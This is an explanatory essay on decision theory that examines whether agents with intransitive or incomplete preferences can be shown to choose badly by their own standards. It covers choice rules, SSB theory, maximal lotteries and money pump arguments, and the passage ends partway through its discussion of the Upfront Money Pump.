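# Can an agent with intransitive or incomplete preferences be shown to act sub-optimally by its own lights?

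## What are intransitive and incomplete preferences?

An agent has intransitive preferences when it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, but does not rank A at least as high as C. An agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither ranks one above the other nor ranks them as equal. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, rules out both. Its defenders often add that violating the theory leaves an agent worse off by the agent's own standards, and philosophers and economists have argued since the 1950s over whether this can be shown.

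### Preference, indifference and gaps

An agent ranks prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, such as a ticket that has a one-in-ten chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays nothing. A final outcome describes the world in every respect the agent cares about. A sure prospect, such as a cup of tea, gives one outcome for certain.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a short book defending expected utility theory, defines the other preference relations in terms of one, "at least as preferred as", written X ≿ Y. For any two prospects X and Y, the agent may or may not rank X at least as high as Y, and may or may not rank Y at least as high as X, which gives four possible cases.

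| X ≿ Y? | Y ≿ X? | The agent's attitude | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X | X ≻ Y |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y | Y ≻ X |
| yes | yes | indifference | X ~ Y |
| no | no | preferential gap | X ∥ Y |

Completeness is the axiom that for all X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. Transitivity is the axiom that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. An agent cannot strictly prefer X to Y and also Y to X, because X ≻ Y by definition rules out Y ≿ X. A cycle of strict preferences therefore needs at least three options.

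Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent's preferences match a utility function, which assigns a number u(o) to each outcome o such that X ≿ Y exactly when Σ u(o)·p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·p_Y(o), where p_X(o) is the probability of o in X. If tea has utility 10, coffee 6 and water 0, the agent prefers a sure coffee, at 6, to a coin toss between tea and water, at ½·10 + ½·0 = 5. For prospects with finitely many outcomes, four axioms entail the theory: Completeness, Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. Independence requires that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a lottery between X and some third prospect Z to a lottery between Y and Z at the same odds, provided the odds give X and Y some chance. Continuity requires that if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, the agent prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other lottery between X and Z. The theory needs Completeness and Transitivity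 because one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so no assignment of numbers can reproduce a gap or a cycle in preferences.

### Cycles, and something milder

Gustafsson's example of cyclic preferences is a coffee drinker who chooses between a cup with one lump of sugar (A), two lumps (B) or three (C). She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when she cannot taste a difference she prefers less sugar for her health. So A ≻ B and B ≻ C. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so C ≻ A. Since A ≿ B and B ≿ C, transitivity requires A ≿ C, but C ≻ A rules that out. Her preferences are still complete, because she ranks every pair.

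Now suppose that she stops worrying about her health and cares only about taste. She is then indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but still prefers three to one (A ~ B, B ~ C and C ≻ A). This also violates Transitivity, since A ≿ B and B ≿ C but not A ≿ C. But she has no cycle of strict preferences, so an argument against cycles does not automatically apply to her. In an intermediate pattern, A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ~ A. Cyclic preferences, where every preference in the cycle is strict, are only one kind of intransitive preferences.

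Rules that seem sensible can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose someone compares three flats, P, Q and R, on rent, size and location, and prefers one flat to another if it is better on at least two of the three criteria. From best to worst, the flats rank P, Q, R on rent; Q, R, P on size; and R, P, Q on location. This person prefers P to Q because of rent and location, Q to R because of rent and size, and R to P because of size and location. Gustafsson notes that majority voting has the same structure, with voters in place of criteria.

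The psychologist Amos Tversky looked for people who choose this way. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) begins with an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two candidates' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer chooses the one with the higher score, and otherwise the one with more experience. If three candidates score 100, 102 and 104, and those with lower scores have more experience, the employer prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

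Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble offered 25 cents less than the one before it but a 1/24 higher chance of winning, and the expected payoff rose from $1.46 to $1.83. He printed the prizes as figures but showed the chances only as black sectors on a disc, which made neighbouring chances hard to compare. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who showed signs of intransitivity, and gave them every pair twenty times over five weekly sessions. For six of the eight, the preferences shown by their majority choices were intransitive, five of them to a statistically significant degree. One subject took the larger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but took the better odds in 85 per cent of the choices between the first and last gambles. When Tversky explained transitivity to his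 subjects, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

He had selected these people because they showed the pattern, and he did not claim that people in general share it. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsider his data and argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preference is still lacking. One reason is that people change their minds. Someone who has a transitive ranking every day, but a different one on different days, can show a cycle in the totals, with the days playing the role that the criteria play in the example of the flats. But such changes cannot bring the sum of the five percentages above 400, because a transitive ranking can agree with at most four of the five links in a circle of five gambles. For the subject just described the sum is 410, but with only twenty choices per pair the excess could easily be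 chance. Whether people have cyclic preferences is also a separate question from whether such preferences would be a mistake.

### Gaps and the small-improvement test

Suppose that someone can have either a Fabergé egg (A) or her long-lost wedding album (B), and prefers neither. She may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. Slightly improving one of the options would help us tell which, but asking her to choose again between the same two would not.

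A sweetening of a prospect X, written X⁺, is just like X except that it is certainly better in one respect the agent cares about. A souring, X⁻, is just like X except that it is certainly worse in one such respect. If an agent is indifferent between two prospects, any sweetening or souring of one of them gives her a preference. Suppose she is indifferent between two pots that each hold $10. If we add a dollar to one pot, she prefers that pot, and if we instead take a dollar from it, she prefers the other. Now suppose we add a dollar to the egg. She prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg without it, so A⁺ ≻ A, but she may still have no preference between the egg with the dollar and the album. If so, she was not indifferent between the egg and the album, and she has a gap. A larger sweetening, such as a million dollars, may still lead her to prefer the egg.

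Strictly, the test doesn't rule out describing her as indifferent both times, so that A ~ B and B ~ A⁺. Together with A⁺ ≻ A, this is the milder intransitivity of the coffee drinker who cares only about taste. The same pattern of hesitation can therefore be described either as intransitive indifference or as a gap that violates no requirement of Transitivity. Gustafsson settles the description by stipulation. He treats a tie as indifference if any souring, however slight, would break it, and as a gap if some souring would leave it in place. Some such convention is necessary if the distinction is to matter in practice, because an agent who conforms perfectly to expected utility theory would be no easier to exploit if we relabeled each of its indifferences as a gap and changed nothing else.

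In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) drop Completeness from their model of choice and represent an agent by a set of utility functions instead of one. They suggest that the set can reflect the agent's lack of confidence in her own tastes, perhaps because she has not had time to think them through. A simple version of this idea accounts for the small-improvement test. Suppose the egg is worth $500 more to her than the album on one way of weighing things and $500 less on another, and she prefers one thing to another only when both ways agree. Adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change which item comes out ahead on either way of weighing, so the gap between the egg and the album remains. But both ways rank the egg with the dollar above the egg without it, so she prefers the egg with the dollar.

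Other philosophers doubt that more time would help. Gustafsson cites Sartre's case of a choice between caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country, which it would be odd for a slightly better train connection to the front to decide. Joseph Raz (1986) took a similar insensitivity to small improvements as a mark of incommensurability between values. Ruth Chang has argued since 1997 that two things can be "on a par", a fourth value relation besides better, worse and equally good. These are claims about how good things are, whereas a preferential gap is a state of the agent. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* makes this distinction by treating ambivalence as a feature of what a person wants, which may correspond to a belief about value but is not itself one. But if Raz or Chang is right, someone whose preferences closely followed the value of things would have gaps, and would have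 them for a reason. Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) describes the attitude from the inside as "tortured ambivalence", which few people feel about a choice between two pots of ten dollars.

### Choosing without ranking

Completeness can seem to hold automatically, because someone offered the egg and the album has to choose something, even if only to walk away. If she reliably takes one of them, she prefers it. If she flips a coin, or takes sometimes one and sometimes the other, she is indifferent. No pattern of choice seems to be left that would count as a gap in her preferences.

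A person with no strict preference between two options may be indifferent or may have a gap. She can flip a coin in either case, so flipping a coin doesn't show that she is indifferent. Offering her the same pair repeatedly can't distinguish the two cases, so we need the further choices in the small-improvement test. Suppose she picks haphazardly between egg and album, and between egg-plus-a-dollar and album, but always takes egg-plus-a-dollar over egg. Then her choices do not fit the hypothesis that she is indifferent and transitive, even though she chose something every time.

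Defining "preference" as whatever the agent chooses would make Completeness very hard to violate, because a single choice would always yield a ranking. But the definition would also count choices made by flipping a coin, out of habit, or by taking whatever is on the left. To show that an agent does badly by its own lights, a critic needs a ranking that the agent would recognise as its own, and choices made in these ways don't provide one.

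The fact that nobody has ranked every possible pair of options is not a good argument against Completeness. Gustafsson answers that a preference is a disposition, so what matters is how the agent would rank two options if it compared them. Similarly, a pocket calculator can add any two numbers we enter without storing the sum of every pair. On this view, pairs that someone has never thought about are no evidence of gaps. She has a gap in her preferences if she does compare the egg with the album and the comparison yields no ranking.

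### Plans, and two kinds of critic

Many of the arguments about such agents concern several choices in a row, which decision theorists draw as decision trees. A square marks a point where the agent chooses, a circle marks a point where chance decides, and each path through the tree ends in something the agent gets. Suppose an agent first chooses between staying in and going out, and then, if she goes out, between pizza and noodles. A plan specifies what to choose at every square she can reach while following it. Her three plans are to stay in, to go out and have pizza, and to go out and have noodles. "Stay in" is a whole plan because someone who follows it never has to choose between pizza and noodles. Each plan has a prospect, and the agent can compare the prospects of plans like any others.

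Sourings let us compare plans without weighing unlike things against each other. If one plan ends in pizza and another ends in the same pizza for a dollar more, we can see what is wrong with paying the extra dollar without comparing pizza with noodles. We do need to know that the agent cares about the dollar. As Gustafsson remarks, freely losing money is not irrational if you do not prefer having more of it.

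That remark points to a difference between external and internal criticism. An external critic says that the agent wants the wrong things, such as that the coffee drinker should forget about her sugar intake or that no heirloom is worth a Fabergé egg. Nothing in the agent's own preferences obliges her to agree. An internal critic accepts what she wants and has to show that she fails to achieve it. The claim that intransitive or incomplete preferences lead an agent to act sub-optimally by its own lights is an internal criticism. Its best-known support is the money pump, a series of offers, known in advance, in which an agent's preferences lead it to pay for what it could have kept for free.

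An internal critic who calls a choice sub-optimal is saying that something better was available. For an agent with one complete and transitive ranking, "better" means higher on that ranking, but the agents in dispute have no such ranking. If the coffee drinker is offered all three cups at once, there is another cup she prefers to whichever one she takes. If someone is offered the egg and the album, she does not prefer the other option to the one she takes, but she does not rank the one she takes at least as high either. The critic could supply the missing ranking for these agents and fault them for falling short of it, but that would assume the axioms whose authority is in question.

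## What standard do an agent's own preferences set?

Preferences compare two prospects at a time, but a menu can hold any number, so a critic who calls a choice sub-optimal needs a choice rule. A choice rule uses the agent's pairwise preferences to determine which options on a menu the agent may choose. If the preferences are complete and transitive and the menu is finite, all the rules below permit exactly the top-ranked option or options. Without Completeness or Transitivity, one rule can forbid a choice that another permits.

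### Best options and maximal options

An option can come top in two senses. In *Reason and Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen (2016) calls an option optimal, or best, if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu, and maximal if no other option on the menu is better. In terms of preference, the agent ranks a best option at least as high as every other option, and prefers no other option to a maximal one. A best option X is always maximal, because X ≿ Y rules out Y ≻ X for any other option Y. If the agent's preferences are complete, a maximal option X is also best, because she must rank X against each Y, and if she does not prefer Y, then X ≿ Y. This second inference needs Completeness but not Transitivity.

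Someone who cannot rank the Fabergé egg against the wedding album has two maximal options and no best one. In Sen's example, terrorists threaten to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf can prevent only one of these. After reasoning as far as he can, he neither prefers saving one to saving the other nor ranks them equally. He can still rank many other pairs, and would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria. If his options also include some of these much worse outcomes, he has good reason to avoid them and choose either of the two options he cannot rank.

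The maximisation rule, as Gustafsson states it, permits an option exactly when the agent prefers nothing else on the menu to it. An agent with gaps can still break this rule. Suppose she can choose the egg for free (A), the egg for one dollar (A⁻) or the album (B), and she has a gap between the album and the egg at either price. She prefers A to A⁻, so the rule permits A and B but forbids A⁻. If we take A off the menu, the rule permits A⁻, which will matter when the options come one after another.

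An agent without cycles of strict preference has a maximal option on every finite menu. Suppose she starts with any option and keeps moving to one she prefers. Without a cycle she never returns to an option she has left, so on a finite menu she must eventually stop, and she stops at a maximal option. This argument holds even if there are gaps in her preferences. If she does have a cycle, a menu containing only the options in it has no maximal option. Brandl and Brandt (2017) note in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that acyclicity is both necessary and sufficient for maximal options when the number of options is finite. An infinite menu may have no maximal option even for someone with ordinary preferences, for example if she can name any whole number of dollars and receive it.

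If only a best option counted as optimal, taking the egg and taking the album would both be sub-optimal, because the agent ranks neither at least as high as the other. A critic who insists on this standard is therefore objecting to the gap in her preferences, whichever she takes. Sen asks why anyone who denies that x is better than y must accept that y is at least as good as x. Answering that a complete ranking would help us decide begs the question, he argues, and overlooks that maximal options are enough for reasoned choice. Buridan's ass starved because it could not tell which of two haystacks was better, although either was plainly better than starving. In an earlier paper, *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen calls this predicament "decisional inescapability", since we may have to choose whether or not we have finished judging. His lecture concerns judgements of what is good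 or just, but the distinction between best and maximal applies to any ranking, including one by preference.

Intransitive preferences need not cause trouble here either. For the coffee drinker who cares only about taste (A ~ B, B ~ C and C ≻ A), both B and C are best on the menu {A, B, C}, and only A is sub-optimal. The rule therefore allows her to choose B or C, though it is a little odd that she may choose B but not A when she is indifferent between them.

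### When nothing is maximal

The coffee drinker with cyclic preferences (A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A) is worse off. If she must take one of the three cups, the maximisation rule forbids every choice. In *Social Rationality*, a chapter on voting, Schwartz (2018) describes the traditional idea that a rational individual always makes a most preferred choice, which she can't do because none of the three cups is most preferred.

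Gustafsson's 2013 argument against cyclic preferences, as Levy (2014) recounts it in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, rests entirely on a single choice from three options, with no trades or exploiters. Whichever option the agent chooses, she prefers another she could have had. On this view, her preferences are defective because they cannot settle a choice, and her willingness to pay for one exchange after another is only a symptom of that defect.

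But a person who can name any number of dollars to receive also prefers another available option, a larger number, to the one she picks, and nobody would call her preferences defective. In his later book, Gustafsson declines to treat taking a soured option when the original was available as a sufficient sign of irrationality, because agents with impeccable preferences would do the same in some infinite series of offers. He worries instead that the agent gives an exploiter something for nothing.

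A defender of the 2013 argument could limit it to finite menus, where only agents with cyclic preferences ever lack a maximal option. But requiring a maximal option on every finite menu is equivalent to requiring that preferences have no cycles. Some people may find the requirement more obvious when it is stated in terms of maximal options, but lacking a maximal option is not a further loss that an agent suffers by having cyclic preferences.

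Levy objects to an earlier step. Calling every choice from the three options sub-optimal assumes that preferences between pairs settle how to choose among three. He borrows the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home because it would seem cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains. Choosing Rome over the mountains, however, would seem cultured, so when offered all three he can happily go to Rome.

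One could reply that Maurice's preferences are not cyclic. Because he cares about cowardice, staying at home as a coward and staying at home with nothing to be ashamed of are different outcomes. Levy accepts that this may be the right description of Maurice, but if we could always split outcomes like this, nobody could ever have cyclic preferences. So there must be agents for whom choosing C over A and choosing C over B are the same outcome. Levy argues that even for these agents, choosing C over both A and B at once may be a different outcome. An agent who prefers C to A when only those two are available therefore need not prefer C to A when B is also available.

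This last move doesn't seem to help an agent whose cycle is genuine. If the presence of B changes what C is for her, her preferences among the options actually on the menu may not be cyclic. If it changes nothing she cares about, she still prefers C to A. But Levy is right that the argument is incomplete, because a preference for C over A does not by itself settle whether she may choose A from a menu of three. The critic also needs Property α, the principle that an option that is permissible on a menu stays permissible when we remove some of the others. Suppose she may choose A from {A, B, C}. By Property α, she may then choose A from {A, C}, which is absurd, since she prefers C and has no other option. The same reasoning rules out choosing B or C from the full menu.

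Property α seems hard to deny when we assume a single ranking that stays the same as we shorten the list of options. If restaurants have such a ranking, the best one in the city must also be the best one on its street, but a cyclic agent has no such ranking of its options.

### The uncovered-choice and top-cycle rules

If we give up Property α, we can look for rules that permit a cyclic agent to choose something. Gustafsson discusses two such rules, which he credits to Schwartz. They permit different choices from a menu of four options. Let A, B and C again be coffee with one, two and three lumps, and let A⁻ be coffee with one lump at a price of one penny. In addition to her cyclic preferences among A, B and C, the coffee drinker prefers A to A⁻ because she would rather keep the penny. She prefers A⁻ to B because she would pay a penny to have one lump instead of two. She also prefers C to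 A⁻, as we would expect given that she prefers C to A.

| Option | What she prefers it to | What she prefers to it |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, A⁻ | C |
| B | C | A, A⁻ |
| C | A, A⁻ | B |
| A⁻ | B | A, C |

No option is maximal, so the maximisation rule forbids all four. The uncovered-choice rule is more discriminating and permits an option if and only if no other option covers it. Option X covers option Y if the agent prefers X to Y and to everything on the menu that she ranks strictly below Y.

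A covers A⁻, because she prefers A to A⁻ and also prefers A to B, the only option she disprefers to A⁻. Nothing covers A, because C is the only option she prefers to A, and she prefers A but not C to B. Nothing covers B, because A and A⁻ are the only options she prefers to B, and she prefers B but neither of them to C. Nothing covers C, because B is the only option she prefers to C, and she prefers C but not B to A. So she may take any of the three free cups but must not pay the penny.

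This verdict depends on her attitude to C and A⁻. If she preferred A⁻ to C, then A would no longer cover A⁻, because she does not prefer A to C. Gustafsson finds it plausible that someone who prefers C to A also prefers C to a souring of A. This applies transitivity to one case, inferring C ≻ A⁻ from C ≻ A and A ≻ A⁻. The agent can accept that inference and keep her cyclic preferences, but the cycle alone does not commit her to it.

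Call a set of options protected if the agent prefers nothing outside the set to anything inside it. The top-cycle rule permits an option if it belongs to a protected set that has no smaller protected set within it. On this menu, her preferences form a loop through all four options, A⁻ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A ≻ A⁻, so a protected set that contains one of them must contain them all. The only protected set is therefore the entire menu, and the rule permits A⁻. If we added a cup of cold coffee that she likes less than any of the others, the rule would forbid her to choose it, because the original four options would still be a protected set without it.

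If she pays a penny for the cup she could have had for free, she breaks the uncovered-choice rule but obeys the top-cycle rule. Yet the uncovered-choice rule is not simply the stricter of the two, because it sometimes permits a choice that the top-cycle rule forbids. Suppose that her sweet tooth and her worries about sugar exactly balance between one lump and three, so that A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ~ A. A is then the only option to which she prefers nothing. The top-cycle rule permits only A, since A forms a protected set by itself. But A does not cover B, because she prefers B to C and does not prefer A to C. The uncovered-choice rule therefore lets her take B, although she prefers A.

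| Preferences | Best | Maximal | Uncovered | Top cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ≻ C | A | A | A | A |
| A ≻ A⁻, with B in a gap with both | none | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| A ~ B, B ~ C, C ≻ A | B, C | B, C | B, C | B, C |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ~ A | A | A | A, B | A |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A | none | none | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| The same cycle, with A⁻ added | none | none | A, B, C | A, B, C, A⁻ |

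### Letting a die decide

So far the coffee drinker has had to choose a specific cup. Suppose she may also choose by rolling a die. Her menu then includes every lottery over the three cups, and we need to know her preferences between lotteries to apply any of the rules. We can't derive those preferences from expected utility theory, because no utility function can represent cyclic preferences.

In 1982 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn proposed a more general theory that can. It gives a number φ(X, Y) to each pair of options, where expected utility theory gives a number to each option. The number measures how strongly the agent prefers X to Y, and it is negative if she prefers Y. Reversing the pair reverses the sign, so φ(Y, X) = −φ(X, Y) and φ(X, X) = 0. For two lotteries p and q, we take the average over all pairs of outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

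φ(p, q) = Σ Σ p(x)·q(y)·φ(x, y).

A function with these properties is skew-symmetric and bilinear, so the theory is called SSB. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015) point out in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* that the function's values for pairs of sure outcomes determine all its other values. Expected utility theory is the special case in which φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q).

Let the three preferences in the cycle be equally strong, so that φ(A, B) = φ(B, C) = φ(C, A) = 1. Let m be the even lottery, which gives each cup a chance of one third. To compare m with a sure cup of A, we calculate

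φ(m, A) = ⅓·φ(A, A) + ⅓·φ(B, A) + ⅓·φ(C, A) = 0 − ⅓ + ⅓ = 0.

The sums for B and C are also zero. For any lottery q over the cups, φ(m, q) is an average of these three sums, so it is zero too, and she is indifferent between m and q. She prefers no lottery to m, so m is maximal, and in fact best.

If a lottery gives A, B and C unequal chances, she prefers at least one of the sure cups to it. Call the chances a, b and c. Comparing the lottery with A, B and C for certain gives c − b, a − c and b − a respectively, where a negative number means she prefers the sure cup. These add up to zero, so at least one is negative unless the chances are equal. Rock-paper-scissors has the same payoffs, and playing each move a third of the time is the only strategy that no opponent can exploit.

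A lottery like m is a maximal lottery. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) credits the idea to a 1965 paper by Germain Kreweras and its systematic development to Fishburn. Both were concerned with voting, where the strengths are majority margins, but the mathematics is the same for one person. Maximal lotteries are the safest strategies in a two-player game whose payoffs are the values of φ, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one exists for any finite set of options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) observes that a sure option is a maximal lottery exactly when nothing beats it, which for a single agent means when it is maximal. An agent with a maximal option therefore doesn't need to randomise.

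If the strengths differ, the chances differ too. Brandl and Brandt give an example with 100 delegates who vote on four budgets. A beats B by 40 votes, while B beats C and C beats A by only 10 votes each. The maximal lottery gives A and B a chance of 1/6 each and C a chance of 2/3. The chance of each of these three is proportional to the margin between the other two, so C gets the largest chance because A beats B by the largest margin. The fourth budget, D, gets no chance, although it beats B by 10 votes.

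In the penny case, if all six preferences on the four-option menu have strength 1, then φ(m, A⁻) = ⅓·(1 − 1 + 1) = ⅓, so she prefers m to A⁻. She also prefers m to any lottery with some chance of ending in A⁻. The result holds even if the penny matters much less to her, as long as paying it does not strengthen her preference for one lump over two or weaken her preference for three lumps over one. Maximal lotteries therefore exclude A⁻, as the uncovered-choice rule does.

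So far we have assumed a good deal about her preferences between lotteries. Brandl and Brandt derive SSB theory from three conditions. Continuity requires that very small changes in the chances do not reverse a strict preference. Convexity requires, roughly, that if she prefers p to q and p to r, she also prefers p to any lottery between q and r. The third is a symmetry condition, which they describe as mild. The theory does not require Transitivity or Independence, but Completeness is built in, because any number φ(p, q) yields either a strict preference or indifference, so the theory is no use to an agent with incomplete preferences.

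Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, point out that an SSB agent who satisfies Independence has transitive preferences and maximises expected utility. An SSB agent can therefore have intransitive preferences only if she violates Independence, as the coffee drinker does. She prefers A to B, so by Independence she should prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. But φ(½A + ½C, ½B + ½C) = ¼·(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = −¼, so she prefers the toss between B and C.

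If she had the same cycle but did satisfy Independence, the die would not help her. Suppose we replaced the even lottery's one-third chance of A with a further one-third chance of C. She prefers C to A, so by Independence she would prefer the new lottery. We can improve any lottery over the three cups in this way, by replacing a cup that has some chance with the cup she prefers to it. So for every lottery on the menu, there is another she prefers. This means randomising can give her a maximal option only if she violates Independence, an axiom that defenders of expected utility theory also want her to accept. By contrast, Hara and colleagues prove that if someone's preferences over lotteries contain no strict cycle and satisfy Completeness, Continuity and Independence, then some sure option is best among all the lotteries over a finite set of prizes.

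Brandl and Brandt remark that an agent who picked her most preferred lottery would not be tempted to exchange it for anything else. That is true of the lottery, but once the die has given her a cup with one lump, she prefers a cup with three.

### Do the preferences select a rule?

If an agent's preferences are incomplete but her strict preferences are transitive, the maximisation, uncovered-choice and top-cycle rules permit the same options on every finite menu. If she prefers Y to X, she also prefers Y to everything she ranks below X, so Y covers X. The smallest protected sets each contain a single maximal option. An internal critic can therefore fault her for taking an option when she preferred another on the menu, and she cannot use either of the other two rules as a defence. If the critic also demands that she choose a best option, that demand comes from the critic rather than from her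 preferences.

It is harder to say what a cyclic agent's preferences require. Two people could have the same preferences among A, B, C and A⁻, and both be clear about them, but follow different rules for choosing. A critic might answer that maximisation is part of what preference means, because someone who prefers C to A is disposed never to take A when C is available. But the cycle would then require three such dispositions, and anyone who has to take one of the three cups must lack at least one of them. She would therefore not have cyclic preferences, and the critic would have no cyclic agent to criticise.

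She can use her preferences to compare rules by what they would get her. But if one rule gets her A, another B and a third C, her preferences between the rules will also be cyclic, and she will need a further rule to choose among them. SSB preferences with equal strengths settle at least one comparison. Picking at random among the uncovered options gives her the even lottery m, while picking at random among the top-cycle options gives each of the four a chance of ¼. For this pair, φ is ¼·⅓ = 1/12, so she prefers to follow the uncovered-choice rule. But this result requires preferences between lotteries that her preferences among the cups do not determine, and she must accept violating Independence.

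She might instead adopt the narrower standard of never taking a souring when the original is on the menu. This rules out A⁻ when A is available but leaves her free to take A, B or C, even though she strictly prefers C to A just as she strictly prefers A to A⁻. She has a reason to treat the two choices differently. When she takes A instead of C, she gets less sugar, which she cares about, whereas when she takes A⁻ instead of A, she loses a penny and gets nothing for it. This reason lies in what she cares about in the cups and does not show up in a list of her pairwise preferences. A critic who relies on this standard can't object to her cycle merely because she always prefers some other cup, and has to show that the cycle would lead her to pay the penny.

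## Do money pumps show that cyclic preferences defeat themselves?

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability "could have a book made against him by a cunning bettor" and would lose whatever happened. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets collects $1.20 and pays back $1 whether or not it rains, so she loses 20 cents. *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) credits Ramsey with the general idea of criticising someone's attitudes by showing how they would leave her worse off.

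Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes applied the idea to preferences in 1955, in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value*. Levy quotes their story of a Mr. S., who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. His head of department lets him move from assistant to associate professor for $25, and then to full professor for another $25. The head then remarks that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor, and offers to arrange that too. If Mr. S. pays a third time, he will be back in the post he started from.

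In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz separates two claims in the money pump argument. The first is that an exploiter can lead someone with cyclic preferences to pay for what she already had. The second is that this vulnerability shows that her preferences are irrational. In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) notes that critics have disputed both claims, and that even if both are true, the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference, not other kinds of intransitivity.

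### The standard pump

The coffee drinker prefers one lump of sugar to two (A ≻ B), two to three (B ≻ C), and three to one (C ≻ A). She would pay a penny to have one lump instead of two (A⁻ ≻ B, where A⁻ is one lump with a penny less), but she still prefers three lumps to A⁻ (C ≻ A⁻). She could escape every pump if she never paid for anything, so Gustafsson assumes that a rational agent who prefers one thing to another would give up at least a little to get it.

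She is holding A, the cup with one lump, and a waiter offers her C in exchange for it. If she accepts, he offers her B for C. If she accepts again, he offers her A back for B and a penny, which would leave her with A⁻. The offers stop if she refuses one. Suppose she chooses myopically, treating each offer as the only choice she will ever make. She takes C because she prefers it to A, then B because she prefers it to C, then A⁻ because she prefers it to B. She has now paid a penny for the cup she started with.

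Comparing all the possible results in advance does not protect her unless she also asks what she will do later. Gustafsson calls a chooser naive if she picks a plan with a result worth choosing and starts on it without asking whether she will stick to it. The coffee drinker might aim for B, which the uncovered-choice rule lets her choose from A, A⁻, B and C. She accepts two offers and has B, as planned. When the third offer arrives, she can no longer get A for free and she prefers A⁻ to B, so she pays and ends up with A⁻.

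To blame an agent's cyclic preferences for her losses, a critic must rule out a failure to think ahead as the cause. The critic must also assume that she knows about all the offers from the start, because losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that an agent who sees what is coming can stop the pump, and "need not act as if he wore blinders".

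We can make this objection precise with backward induction, in which the agent predicts her later choices and treats them as fixed when she makes earlier ones. The standard pump then fails. At the third offer she would choose A⁻ over B. At the second offer, accepting therefore leads to A⁻ and refusing leaves her with C, which she prefers, so she would refuse. At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to C and refusing leaves her with A, so she accepts. She makes one exchange, pays nothing, and ends up with a cup she prefers to the one she had. If she instead preferred A⁻ to C, she would foresee that the first exchange leads to A⁻, and would keep A.

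### Offers that come back

Foresight protects against the standard pump because a refusal ends the offers. In 1997, Rabinowicz found that a more persistent exploiter can remove this protection. The waiter now makes exactly three offers, whatever she answers. Each time, he offers the next exchange for the cup she is holding, which is C for A, B for C, or A⁻ for B. If she refuses, he repeats the offer in the next round. The table shows the solution, worked backwards from the last round.

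| Round | She holds | If she accepts, she ends up with | If she refuses, she ends up with | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | C | A | accept |
| 3 | C | B | C | accept |
| 3 | B | A⁻ | B | accept |
| 2 | A | B | C | accept |
| 2 | C | A⁻ | B | accept |
| 1 | A | A⁻ | B | accept |

If she refuses the first offer, for example, she expects to accept the next two and finish with B. She prefers A⁻ to B, so she accepts the first offer, then the second and the third. She pays a penny for her original cup, which she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. Rabinowicz extends the result to cycles of any length and any number of trips round the cycle, as long as the payments stay too small to reverse her preferences.

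This argument depends on what she expects to do after refusing the first offer. That refusal is irrational according to backward induction itself, and someone who has just chosen irrationally has some reason to doubt that her next choice will be rational. If we allow such doubts, she can coherently reach a different conclusion. In Gustafsson's version, she predicts that if she accepted the first offer, she would then foolishly refuse the other two and be left with C. If she refused the first offer, she would end up with B as before. She prefers B to C, so she should refuse, and she never pays the penny. Accepting is then the irrational move, so the only mistakes she predicts are ones that would follow an earlier mistake.

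Rabinowicz answered this worry by arguing that, in such a short series, an agent who starts out firmly convinced of her own rationality could dismiss a lapse as an isolated mistake. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, objects that this answer protects the argument only when it is applied to agents with that conviction. He adds that the agent must also predict what she would do in the last round after refusing twice, and that two isolated mistakes in a row would be quite a coincidence.

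### Paying up front

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) avoids the difficulty by putting the payment first. In their Upfront Money Pump, the coffee drinker again starts with A, but accepting an offer now ends the series.

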